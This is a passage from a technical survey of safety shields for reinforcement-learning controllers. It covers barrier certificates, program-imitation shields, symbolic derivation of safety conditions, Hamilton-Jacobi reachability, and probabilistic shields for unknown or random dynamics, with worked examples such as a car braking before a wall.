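Suppose the car chooses its acceleration every half second and can speed up by at most 2 metres per second every second. A shield can then predict d and v at the end of the half second and accept the choice if 10d − v² is still at least 0. Otherwise it applies full braking. At 10 metres per second, full acceleration takes the car 5.25 metres forward and leaves it at 11 metres per second, from which it needs another 12.1 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows full acceleration only if the wall is at least 17.35 metres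 away. It allows constant speed at 15 metres or more and requires full braking at exactly 10 metres. Checking only the end of the half second is enough because no action can make 10d − v² rise again after it has fallen.

The same method works for any plant with a backup controller and a set φ that the plant never leaves under that controller. The shield accepts an action if every possible next state lies in φ, and otherwise uses the backup controller's action. Either way the plant stays in φ. The actions can be real numbers because the shield never searches through them for a replacement.

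For the car, φ is the whole winning region, because if 10d is less than v², the car reaches the wall still moving even under full braking. For most nonlinear plants, φ is only part of the winning region, and finding it is the hard step. No algorithm can always succeed, since the search for an invariant is undecidable even for polyhedra and linear programs.

### Imitating a neural network with a short program

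Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start from a neural network that controls the plant well but has no guarantee. They found that verification tools for neural networks were ineffective when the plant was complex and had to stay safe indefinitely. They leave the network unchanged and synthesize a much simpler program that imitates it, prove the program safe, and use it as the backup controller.

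Their main example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to stay upright. The state is the rod's angle η and angular velocity ω. The rod starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90.

The user gives the shape of the program, for instance a weighted sum of η and ω, and a random search adjusts the weights to make the program imitate the network. The search runs the program in simulation, compares its actions with the network's in the states the program visits, and adds a large penalty for unsafe states. For the pendulum, the search found −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against the direction in which the rod leans and moves. Training such a program directly by reinforcement learning worked worse. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's control action to between −1 and 1, direct training failed despite much tuning, while imitation quickly found a safe program.

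**An invariant.** The method next looks for a polynomial E with three properties:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the plant from s to s′.

E starts at or below 0 and never rises, so the states with E ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. Control theorists call a function like E a barrier certificate, and v² − 10d is one for the car under full braking.

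The user chooses a maximum degree, and every product of variables up to that degree gets an unknown coefficient. With two variables and degree 4, there are 15 coefficients. A solver looks for values that allow the required inequalities to be written in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. This is a convex optimization problem, for which efficient solvers exist. If the solver finds nothing, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might work.

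**Splitting.** One simple program may not be safe from every starting state. If the proof fails, the method picks a starting state, halves the region around it and tries again with a new program, until a proof succeeds. It then looks for a starting state that the invariant doesn't cover and repeats the process from there. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, whose velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where x is the position and a the control action. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that excluded the starting state (2.249, 2). A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states. The backup controller uses the first program inside the first invariant and the second program elsewhere. The splitting may never end, because the regions can become arbitrarily small.

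At run time, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to and accepts the action if that state lies in one of the invariants. Otherwise, the shield uses the program's action.

The proof applies to a simplified model of the plant. Zhu and colleagues replace non-polynomial terms with Taylor approximations and compute each step of 0.01 seconds with Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during the step. For a car braking from 10 metres per second, Euler's method gives a stopping distance of 10.05 metres, when the exact distance is 10 metres. Overestimating the stopping distance is safe, but for an accelerating car the method underestimates the distance travelled. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants. Their model allows a bounded disturbance in the rates of change, which could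 account for such errors if their size were known.

### Fifteen plants with up to 18 variables

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 plants, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven of them, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. "Overhead" is the running time the shield adds.

| Plant | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Synthesis |
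|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 67 s |
| Pendulum, limit of 23 degrees | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 1,107 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 998 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 185 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 183 s |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 609 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1,217 s |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 618 s |

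The shields prevented all of these failures. The oscillator's shield intervened most often, but it changed only 1.9% of the network's five million decisions. On every other plant, the shield changed less than 0.04%.

A shield can intervene often without being too strict. In the platoon of eight cars, every state where the shield intervened was unsafe for the network, which often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

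The program is safe, so it could control the plant alone, but it takes longer than the shielded network to reach a steady state. With the pole on a cart, the program took an average of 1,913 steps and the shielded network took 681. With the self-driving car, the program took an average of 514 steps and the shielded network took 146.

A low intervention rate depends on the network as well as the shield. The pendulum's invariant covers much less than the permitted range of angles and speeds, but a well-trained network rarely drives the pendulum out of it. A controller that explores widely, as one does early in training, would trigger the shield far more often.

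The degree of the polynomial affects both permissiveness and cost. In a separate experiment with a limit of two hours, Zhu and colleagues varied it:

| Plant | Degree | Time for the proof | Interventions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car | 2 | none found | – | – |
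| Self-driving car | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 8 | none found | – | – |

The intervention counts are much higher than in the main experiment, so only comparisons within this table are informative. A higher polynomial degree allows a larger invariant and thus fewer interventions, but the shield has to evaluate more terms at every step.

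The number of coefficients explains the failure on the platoon. A polynomial in the platoon's 16 variables has 153 coefficients at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. For a fixed degree, this number grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially, and a grid with 100 cells per axis would need 10^32 cells for the platoon.

When the plant changes, a new shield can protect the old network. After Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures with 8,748 interventions. It took 581 seconds to synthesize, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds.

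### A shield that improves during training

These shields need a trained network to imitate, so they can't protect the plant while the network is learning. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, begin with a simple safe controller that the user writes by hand and improve it as learning goes on. Their system, Revel, repeats three steps:

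1. It trains a neural network to imitate the current backup controller.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the current shield active.
3. It fits a new backup controller to the improved network, proves it safe, and replaces the old controller and its invariant.

The backup controllers are piecewise linear. To fit one, Revel divides the state space with planes and adjusts a linear controller in each part. Before each adjustment, it proves that a range of nearby controllers is safe, and it keeps the result within that range. Revel never has to verify the network, which matters because existing tools failed to verify any network from these benchmarks within half an hour.

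Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with a fixed shield on ten benchmarks. Revel performed better on four, two of them by a very large margin. In a cruise control task, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while Revel let it close the gap faster without crashing. Two learning methods without worst-case guarantees, one of them designed for safety, each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten benchmarks.

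Synthesizing and proving new shields took 87% of the total time on average, excluding two benchmarks with simple safety requirements. On one obstacle task, it took 7.7 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for training the network. The user also has to supply a piecewise linear model that covers everything the plant might do. The safety requirements in the experiments covered only a bounded time, so the proofs don't guarantee safety after that.

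Other backup controllers fit the same scheme. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a linear controller with a polytope as its invariant, for plants whose model the system has to learn.

### Deriving the condition as a formula

The car's condition came from a short hand calculation. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates such calculations for hybrid systems. The user supplies the differential equations, a finite list of actions and the safety requirement, and the tool fills in the blanks left for the invariant and the condition on each action.

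Their main example is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before position e. It can accelerate at the rate A or brake at the rate B, and it makes a new decision after at most T seconds. The tool finds the invariant

e − p > v²/(2B)

and allows acceleration only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

With B = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.5, this formula gives 17.35 metres at 10 metres per second, the same distance as in the car example. Because A, B and T remain symbols, the same formula works for every train. A grid would need an extra dimension for each symbol.

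The tool starts from a logical description of the winning region. The controller and the plant take turns forever, so this description contains a loop, and evaluating it may never end. The tool therefore first considers a controller that chooses one action and keeps it forever. If choosing an action again changes nothing, as with braking, the loop becomes a single continuous motion. The tool solves the equations of that motion and eliminates the quantifiers.

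Repeating one action forever isn't always enough to stay safe. In another example, a robot moves left along a corridor of width 2R and has to turn down into a side passage of the same width, because a dead end lies beyond it. It can only go left or down, at speed V. Going down forever is safe inside the passage but not before it, so the tool also considers controllers that switch actions once. If T is the time between decisions, these controllers are also safe before the passage when VT < 2R, because the robot is then certain to get a chance to turn while level with the passage. At 1 metre per second and with a passage 2 metres wide, it must be able to decide more often than every 2 seconds.

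Each additional switch can enlarge the invariant, and every intermediate result is already sound. Some plants, such as a car that has to circle a track at constant speed, need infinitely many switches. Kabra and colleagues show that a result is the whole winning region by proving that the environment can force a violation from every state outside it.

The tool solved eight benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds each, and a separate theorem prover confirmed all the results. Six of the results covered the whole winning region, though the tests for this were not yet automatic. The other two benchmarks, a parachute jump and a steering robot, have differential equations without usable exact solutions, so the tool used approximations. Eliminating quantifiers still takes the most computation, as it did for the bouncing ball. One benchmark took 26 seconds, but would have exceeded a 20-minute limit if the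 tool had not simplified intermediate formulas.

Kabra and colleagues argue that numerically computed shields scale poorly and lack rigorous guarantees because they divide a continuous space into pieces. The objection about guarantees applies to sampled grids but not to conservative ones.

### Neural certificates

The certificate E can be a neural network instead of a polynomial, and much recent work trains one. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the usual procedure alternates between a learner, which fits the network to sampled states, and a verifier, which checks the conditions for all states. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the learner adds that state to its samples and continues training. The tool FOSSIL builds certificates and controllers this way.

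The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so any method can propose the candidate. *BarrierBench* (2025), for example, uses large language models to propose a barrier certificate and a controller together.

Verification is also the bottleneck. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, where the usual derivative doesn't exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition for such networks that holds exactly when the plant can't leave the certified set. An older method had to list every combination of pieces that meets the set's border, and this step took the most computation.

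### Inside or outside the winning region

All these invariants lie inside the winning region. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, approach it from outside. Their plants follow polynomial equations and have no opponent. For a plant that moves in steps, the idea is to choose a number α between 0 and 1 and look for a polynomial g such that

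g(s) ≥ α·g(s′)

for every safe state s and every action, where s′ is the next state. If the plant starts at s₀ and is still safe at sₜ after t steps, then g(s₀) ≥ αᵗ·g(sₜ). The safe set is bounded, so g is bounded on it, and the right-hand side tends to 0. A state from which the plant can stay safe forever must therefore have g ≥ 0, and any state with g < 0 is lost.

A simple example is a plant that doubles x at every step, where x must stay between −1 and 1. With α = 1/2 and g(x) = −x², the condition holds because −x² ≥ −2x². Since g is negative everywhere except at 0, every nonzero state is lost.

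As the permitted degree grows, the volume of the outer set converges to that of the winning region. Each approximation takes a single convex optimization, and the user supplies only the problem. An inner set is harder to compute because its condition has to hold for a suitable choice of actions. The controller and the polynomial are then both unknown, and their product makes the problem non-convex. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the program before they search for E.

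As in the two-variable game, an outer set can't serve as a shield because it may contain lost states. Suppose an outer approximation for the car is d ≥ 0 and 10d − v² ≥ −4. It contains the state where the car is 9.6 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at 2 metres per second. A shield built from this set would let the car reach that state and run out of acceptable actions only just before the wall. Korda and colleagues call it a drawback that their sets are "from the outside and therefore not invariant".

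Outer sets are still useful. If the starting state lies outside one, no shield exists. An outer set also bounds how much a more permissive shield could gain, since the winning region lies between it and any inner set.

An inner set can come very close to the winning region. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the backup controller to reach a small set known to be safe. In a test with a unicycle at 5 metres per second, the states from which it did so within 3 seconds covered 98.18% of those that a fine grid classified as safe. The grid only approximates the winning region numerically, and the figure applies to a single speed.

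Some methods can wrongly label states either safe or unsafe. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the usual grid algorithms for viability kernels are correct only in the limit as cells shrink, and that at any particular cell size they may label unsafe states safe. This happens because the algorithms consider only selected states in each cell. For example, a cell of the car's state space might cover distances from 10 to 11 metres and speeds from 9.5 to 10.5 metres per second. The car can stop from the centre of this cell, but not from the corner at 10 metres and 10.5 metres per second.

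Their own method avoids this because its bounds hold for every state in a cell. For the car that has to avoid an obstacle, the method certified 973,616 of the grid's 1.7 million cells as safe and 464,032 as lost, and left about 17% undecided. They then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and the car always kept at least the guaranteed distance.

### Value functions and barrier functions

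Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the value that Tabbara and colleagues bound, the smallest future safety margin under the best control, and can also allow for disturbances. For the braking car, with the distance to the wall as the margin, this value is

V(d, v) = d − v²/10

This is the invariant quantity divided by 10, so V ≥ 0 describes the same set. Such a formula generally isn't known, so a solver has to compute V from a partial differential equation, usually on a grid. Tabbara and colleagues note that the standard solvers don't account for grid errors, so their sets can also be wrong in either direction. For their car, such a solver took 2 hours and 14 minutes and gave no guarantee, while their own method took under 3 seconds. The two methods solved somewhat different problems, since the solver worked in continuous time.

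A control barrier function h marks an invariant set, the states where h ≥ 0, and also determines how strongly the shield intervenes. Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that on the border of this set, where h = 0, some action must keep h from falling. The distance to the wall, d, fails this condition because a car still moving at d = 0 gets closer whatever it does. The function h = 10d − v² meets it because full braking keeps h constant.

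Away from the border, h may fall, but no faster than γh for some positive constant γ. At each step the shield picks the action closest to the proposed one that respects this limit. For many robots, this optimization problem is small enough to solve in real time. With γ = 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car may no longer accelerate at 20 metres from the wall, must brake at half strength at 15, and must brake fully at 10. The shield therefore intervenes gradually rather than at the last moment. With a larger γ, it intervenes later and more abruptly. The limit applies at each instant, so a controller that acts only twice a second needs an additional margin.

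Computing V on a grid is practical only in low dimensions. Zhu and colleagues put the limit at about five in 2019. Tabbara and colleagues' computer ran out of memory on the five-dimensional bicycle, which suggests that the limit hasn't moved far. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network to satisfy the differential equation at randomly sampled states. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned value functions for benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

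A small error near the border of the safe set can make an unsafe state look safe, so even an accurate value function may be unsound. A network gives the exact value function only if its error in the equation is zero over the whole domain (*ConDR*, 2026). *ConDR* trains the network to overestimate the set of unsafe states, so that its errors tend to be on the safe side. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) states that learned certificates need formal verification before their safe sets can be relied on. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach has difficulty with high-dimensional plants whose dynamics and constraints are complex.

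Tonkens and colleagues repair a function learned by a neural network instead of computing a new one. Their algorithm puts the function on a grid and selects the cells near the border of its supposed safe set. It applies the usual Hamilton-Jacobi update to these cells, keeps those whose value fell, adds any neighbours near the border, and repeats this until no cells are left. If the process ends, the result is the largest invariant part of the original set, so it removes states that were wrongly labelled safe but can't add any that the network missed. On a two-dimensional cruise control problem and two quadcopter models, it was 10 to 100 times faster than updating the whole grid. The guarantee applies only to the discretized state space, and the algorithm needs a grid around the border, which limits it to plants with few dimensions.

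## Plants with unknown or random dynamics

The methods for nonlinear plants require equations for the plant and a bound on every disturbance. Many plants have no reliable equations, and some have unbounded noise. A shield for such a plant usually has a weaker guarantee, for example that at most 1% of runs become unsafe.

### Why "never" becomes "rarely"

Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which gives arbitrarily large errors a positive probability. Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from a wall, and in each step a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres shifts its position. The probability that a single error carries it into the wall is about 8 × 10^(−24). Unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones in a safety game, so the environment wins from every state and no shield exists.

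When the model is learned from data, finitely many observations can't rule out a rare event, as with the test runs of the bouncing ball.

A guarantee may therefore contain two probabilities, as in "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs are unsafe". The risk (1%) comes from the randomness of the plant, and the confidence (95%) comes from the randomness of the data. If engineers repeated the procedure many times with new data each time, up to 5% of the resulting shields could have a risk above 1%, possibly far above it.

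A shield has a risk of at most p over T steps if, for every permitted starting state and every controller,

P(the state is safe at steps 0, 1, ..., T) ≥ 1 − p

The number of steps matters as much as p. If each step has an independent risk of 0.1%, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Even if the steps aren't independent, the risk of a whole episode is at most the sum of the risks of its steps. Keeping the risk of each step to at most 0.001% therefore keeps the risk of a 1,000-step episode to at most 1%.

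A shield cannot allow the same positive risk at every step of an infinite run, because independent risks of a fixed size eventually lead to a violation with probability 1. The allowed risk has to shrink fast enough for its sum to stay finite. For example, allowing a risk of 6p/(π²t²) in step t gives a total of p. With p = 1%, the allowed risk is about 0.6% in the first step but only about 6 in a billion in the thousandth, so the shield becomes stricter the longer the plant runs.

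### Learning the motion while a backup controller stands by

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* describes a shield that predicts the plant's motion from data. The user doesn't have to know the plant's equations but must supply a linear backup controller and a set of states that the plant never leaves while that controller is running. The dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Disturbances must come from a known, bounded set, and the sensor noise must be normally distributed with a known spread.

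A Gaussian process predicts an unknown quantity as a normal distribution instead of a single number. The distribution is narrow near past observations and wide far from them. The shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how much the variable will change in the next step. It then checks each proposed action:

1. Start from the measured state, with the sensor noise as its uncertainty.
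2. Predict the result of the proposed action, followed by N steps of the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability.
3. Accept the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.
4. Otherwise, use the backup controller's action.

In a region with little data, the ellipsoids are wide and soon overlap the unsafe states, so the shield turns the plant back. As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and the shield allows more actions. The plant may also leave the invariant set, as long as the backup controller can bring it back within N steps.

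When the shield accepts an action, it has just checked that the backup controller can recover afterwards. If it rejects the next action, the backup controller continues along the route it has already checked. A violation therefore requires that one of the accepted checks was wrong, and the risks of these checks add up. With a risk of 0.01% per step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 98%, and one of 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. (The paper's table gives the risk per step as 0.001%, but its bounds fit 0.01%.)

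Predicting with formulas takes less computation than simulating. To confirm with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.01%, each check would need about 46,000 simulations without a failure, whereas the formulas take the same amount of computation at any level of risk. For a pole balanced on a cart, with 20 recovery steps, the formulas took 1.7 seconds and 5,000 simulations took 36 seconds.

For the bound to hold, the model's errors must stay within a known multiple of its uncertainty, and the predicted distributions must be close to normal. In the paper's tests for normality, the predictions for the pole on a cart passed at most of the steps. In the tasks with obstacles, the distributions were too skewed at every step from 12 to 20.

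The ellipsoids also appear to be too small for the stated risk. Their radius of 3.82 standard deviations comes from the normal distribution of a single variable, which exceeds that limit less than once in 10,000 times. In four dimensions, about 1 state in 180 falls outside an ellipsoid of this radius, and the radius would have to be about 4.85 to leave out only 1 in 10,000. The smaller radius is enough to limit the chance of crossing one flat border at one moment, but a check usually covers several borders and many moments. Larger ellipsoids would fix this but make the shield stricter.

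The guarantee also does not cover the start of training. The learner begins with random experience, and violations occurred until the model was accurate enough. The table shows the average reward and percentage of safe runs at the end of training. DMPS, an earlier shield, needs the exact dynamics and was tested without noise. CPO is a learning method that limits only the average amount of unsafe behaviour.

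| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart with a balanced pole | 30.7 / 100% | 65.1 / 100% | 152.0 / 98.0% |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | 91.3 / 100% | 81.2 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% |
| Steering a point past an obstacle | 22.9 / 100% | 20.2 / 100% | 15.3 / 93.9% |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000 / 100% | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 97.6% |

The hopping robot shows how much the shield depends on its backup controller. The invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, and the robot collected the full reward for staying upright without learning to hop. Invariance was tested with 256 simulations per candidate rather than proved. For most of the other tasks, the backup controller came from a linear approximation of the plant's true equations, so the experiments don't show how to obtain a backup controller when those equations are unknown.

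### Probabilities known only within a range

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a plant in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for robust MDPs, where these probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. Control is again a game, but the opponent now chooses the probabilities from this set instead of choosing the next state.

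The ranges come from running a simulator many times for every state and action and computing a confidence interval for each transition's probability. For all the intervals to be correct at once with 95% confidence, the permitted 5% chance of error must be divided among them, so a larger model needs more samples.

Transitions that never occurred in the samples could still exist. The user must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. For example, if that minimum is 5% and the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities sum to more than 95%, no other transition is possible.

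The shield needs a number β(s) for each state s that is at least as large as the lowest achievable risk from there. β is 1 in unsafe states, and in all others it must satisfy

β(s) ≥ min over actions of the max over allowed probabilities of the expected β(next state)

Like an inductive invariant, β doesn't have to be exact, since any function that passes this one-step test is a valid upper bound.

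While the plant runs, the shield keeps a risk budget, which starts at p. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with a probability between 10% and 20%, and otherwise to state B. The values of β are 10% in A and 1% in B. In the worst case, the expected risk is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The shield therefore allows the action. It can give the unused 2.2 percentage points to B, whose budget rises to 3.75%, because 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 5%. The controller can then take some risk in B, but in A it has to play as safely as β requires. The controller may also choose at random. With the same 5% budget, it could take an action with an 8% risk half the time and one with a 2% risk the other half.

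The shield works on a finite abstraction that groups states if they are equivalent for safety. States in the same group must agree on every property used in the safety requirement and must lead to each group with the same probabilities. In a Pacman game, for example, the abstraction keeps the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost but ignores the coins. This leaves 4,624 states, although the coins alone have up to 2^28 configurations. The abstraction preserves the risk exactly but not the reward, so the learner still sees the full state.

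A grid over a continuous plant rarely meets this condition. Suppose each step adds a normal error with standard deviation 1 to a position x. From the cell between 0 and 1, the probability of reaching the cell between 1 and 2 is 14% if x is 0 and 34% if x is 1. In principle, a range from 14% to 34% could cover the whole cell, but deriving it requires knowledge of the plant, because random samples from the cell give only an average probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested only environments with finitely many states.

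**What completeness adds.** By the soundness theorem, every strategy that the shield allows has a risk of at most p, whichever probabilities in the ranges are the true ones. The completeness theorem concerns the opposite direction. For every safe strategy, the shield allows one that behaves almost identically and therefore earns almost the same reward. If β exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most e, and its value at the start is β₀, the two strategies differ in at most this share of runs:

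e / (e + p − β₀)

With p = 5%, β₀ = 3% and e = 0.1%, this is 4.8%. If β is exact, the shield does not exclude any safe strategy that would earn more.

The theorem also requires that the sequence of groups and actions determines the full history. Pacman meets this condition because the route determines which coins are left. One of the test environments, a media streaming task, doesn't meet it because its abstraction ignores a data buffer whose level changes at random. The shield is still sound there, but it might exclude the best safe strategy. For a plant with learned ranges, their width adds to the loss of reward, but this added loss disappears as the number of samples grows.

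Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action in six environments. With few samples, the ranges could be so wide that no shield existed. Every shield they could build met the required safety level, and rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the number of samples increased. Treating the observed frequencies as exact often gave high rewards, but the resulting shield frequently missed the safety level when the number of samples was small or medium.

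Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. Fifteen safe episodes are compatible with a failure rate of about 30% by the formula used for the bouncing ball, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of safety than these tests. The guarantee covers the entire learning process, but only because the sampling happens before learning starts. The simulator has to run every action in every state of the abstraction, including the dangerous ones.

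### Estimating a winning region from data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura et al., 2026) estimates a probabilistic counterpart of the winning region directly from observed transitions. A set is an (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from each of its states, some strategy keeps the plant inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

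The method assumes a linear MDP, in which the probability of moving into any given region is a weighted sum of known functions of the state and action, and only the weights are unknown. The expected value of any quantity at the next step is then a weighted sum of the same functions, so ordinary regression can estimate it. The method then runs the algorithm for finite games, but removes a state if a cautious lower bound on the best probability of staying in the current set for N steps from that state is below 1 − ε. The bound is the regression estimate minus a margin, which is larger where data are scarce.

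For a set fixed in advance, the result of one round lies inside the true result with the chosen confidence. But this procedure uses the same data to choose the set and to judge it, so chance errors can make a bad set look good. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify the final set with fresh data. Their argument requires a data-collection strategy that doesn't depend on the current shield. Without a simulator, someone would presumably have to collect these data under the initial shield.

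The user must know the functions in the sum and supply an initial safe set with safe actions for each of its states. If these are correct and every enlarged set passes its own test with fresh data, the guarantee holds throughout learning. With N = 1, as in the published algorithm, ε is a risk per step, so the risk accumulates over a long run.

One test of the shield used a car that has to gain momentum in a valley. For each of two learning methods, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. With the shield, one method reached the goal in 28 runs instead of 23, but the other reached it in only 20 instead of 23, probably because the shield restricted the fast motion needed to climb the hill.

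The result is encouraging, but the theory assumes a linear MDP, and this car isn't one. The car moves without noise, so each action in a given state has a single certain outcome, and a weighted sum with finitely many terms can't reproduce infinitely many different certain outcomes. Hashimoto and colleagues also used a tuned confidence margin instead of the theoretical one.

### Shields from learned world models

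Robots that rely on cameras have too many possible inputs for any of these methods. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, used DreamerV3, a learning system whose neural networks predict how a scene will develop. At every step, their shield simulates several possible futures in this learned model. If too many contain a violation, a backup controller takes over. The system also learns this controller, so the user only has to supply a signal that marks violations, not a model or a safe set.

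Their theorem says how many simulated futures are needed to estimate the probability of a violation in the next n steps. For an error of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence, the number is

(2/0.1²) × ln(2/0.01) ≈ 1,060

This assumes that the learned model is accurate in every state. With n = 20, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true dynamics must not exceed 0.0000125. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that meeting it may require exploring the whole state space.

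The shield was tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, against a version of DreamerV3 that penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty automatically. On the simplest task, the shielded learners committed between 9,354 and 13,937 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for the DreamerV3 version, and earned slightly less reward. Learning with the shield was still far from safe. Violations during learning are almost unavoidable with this design because the model learns to recognize them from past violations.

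The shield also relied on the learner being penalised for unsafe behaviour. Without this penalty, the task and backup controllers conflicted, because the first kept driving the robot toward the hazard and the second kept braking.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, developed a related approach with firmer guarantees for small, finite plants. It handles regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognize, such as "after picking up a diver, return to the surface within 30 steps". RECREG trains one controller for the task and another to minimize the risk of a violation. The shield accepts an action if the risk is below a threshold when the second controller takes over immediately afterwards. What the guarantee covers depends on what the user knows:

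| Mode | What the user knows about the transitions | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | their probabilities | from the first step |
| Model-based | nothing; the learner estimates the probabilities | after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | nothing; the learner estimates the risk directly | once learning has converged |

The last two modes also assume that danger shows within a limited number of steps. In the model-based mode, the theorem requires a very large number of visits to each combination of state and action. With 100 states, a limit of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the main factor in that number is (10/0.01)² × 100, or 100 million. Violations may occur throughout these visits. In the experiments, both learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all environments with far less data.

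Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with ProbShield for the case where the probabilities are known. ProbShield distributes a risk budget over the next states. It can in theory allow every safe strategy, but its learner must choose budgets as well as actions. Learners earned more reward with RECREG on all four tasks, for example 26.3 instead of 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. A more permissive shield is therefore not always better for the learner, because the best permitted strategy may be harder to find.

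For the Atari game Seaquest, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3. The combination earned more reward than the earlier world-model shield and kept the violation rate low for both requirements tested. One requirement was that the submarine avoid enemies, not run out of oxygen, and surface only with a diver on board. Playing the game well already involves doing most of this, and DreamerV3 rarely violated the requirement even without a shield. The other requirement, a 30-step deadline for the diver, is a more informative test because an agent that only maximizes its score has less reason to meet it.

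## Sensors, timing and changing surroundings

Most of the shields described so far have access to the plant's current state, act on it immediately and enforce a requirement that the user fixed in advance. A real controller reads its sensors at intervals, and the readings are rounded and arrive late. It may also observe only part of its surroundings and meet obstacles that nobody listed beforehand. A shield can allow for each of these problems, but it then forbids more actions, takes longer to compute, or both.

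### Late readings

Suppose a car moves towards a wall at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop under full braking. If its shield acts every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel 1 metre at constant speed before the shield can make it brake, so it needs 11 metres. If the distance reading is also 0.1 seconds old, the car is already 1 metre closer to the wall than the reading indicates, and the shield has to start braking at a reading of 12 metres.

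The extra distance from a delay grows in proportion to the speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. For the same car, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 3 metres to a braking distance of 90 metres at 30 metres per second, and 20 centimetres to one of 40 centimetres at 2 metres per second. Delay can therefore matter a great deal for slow robots in tight spaces. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can cause violations even when a controller normally performs acceptably.

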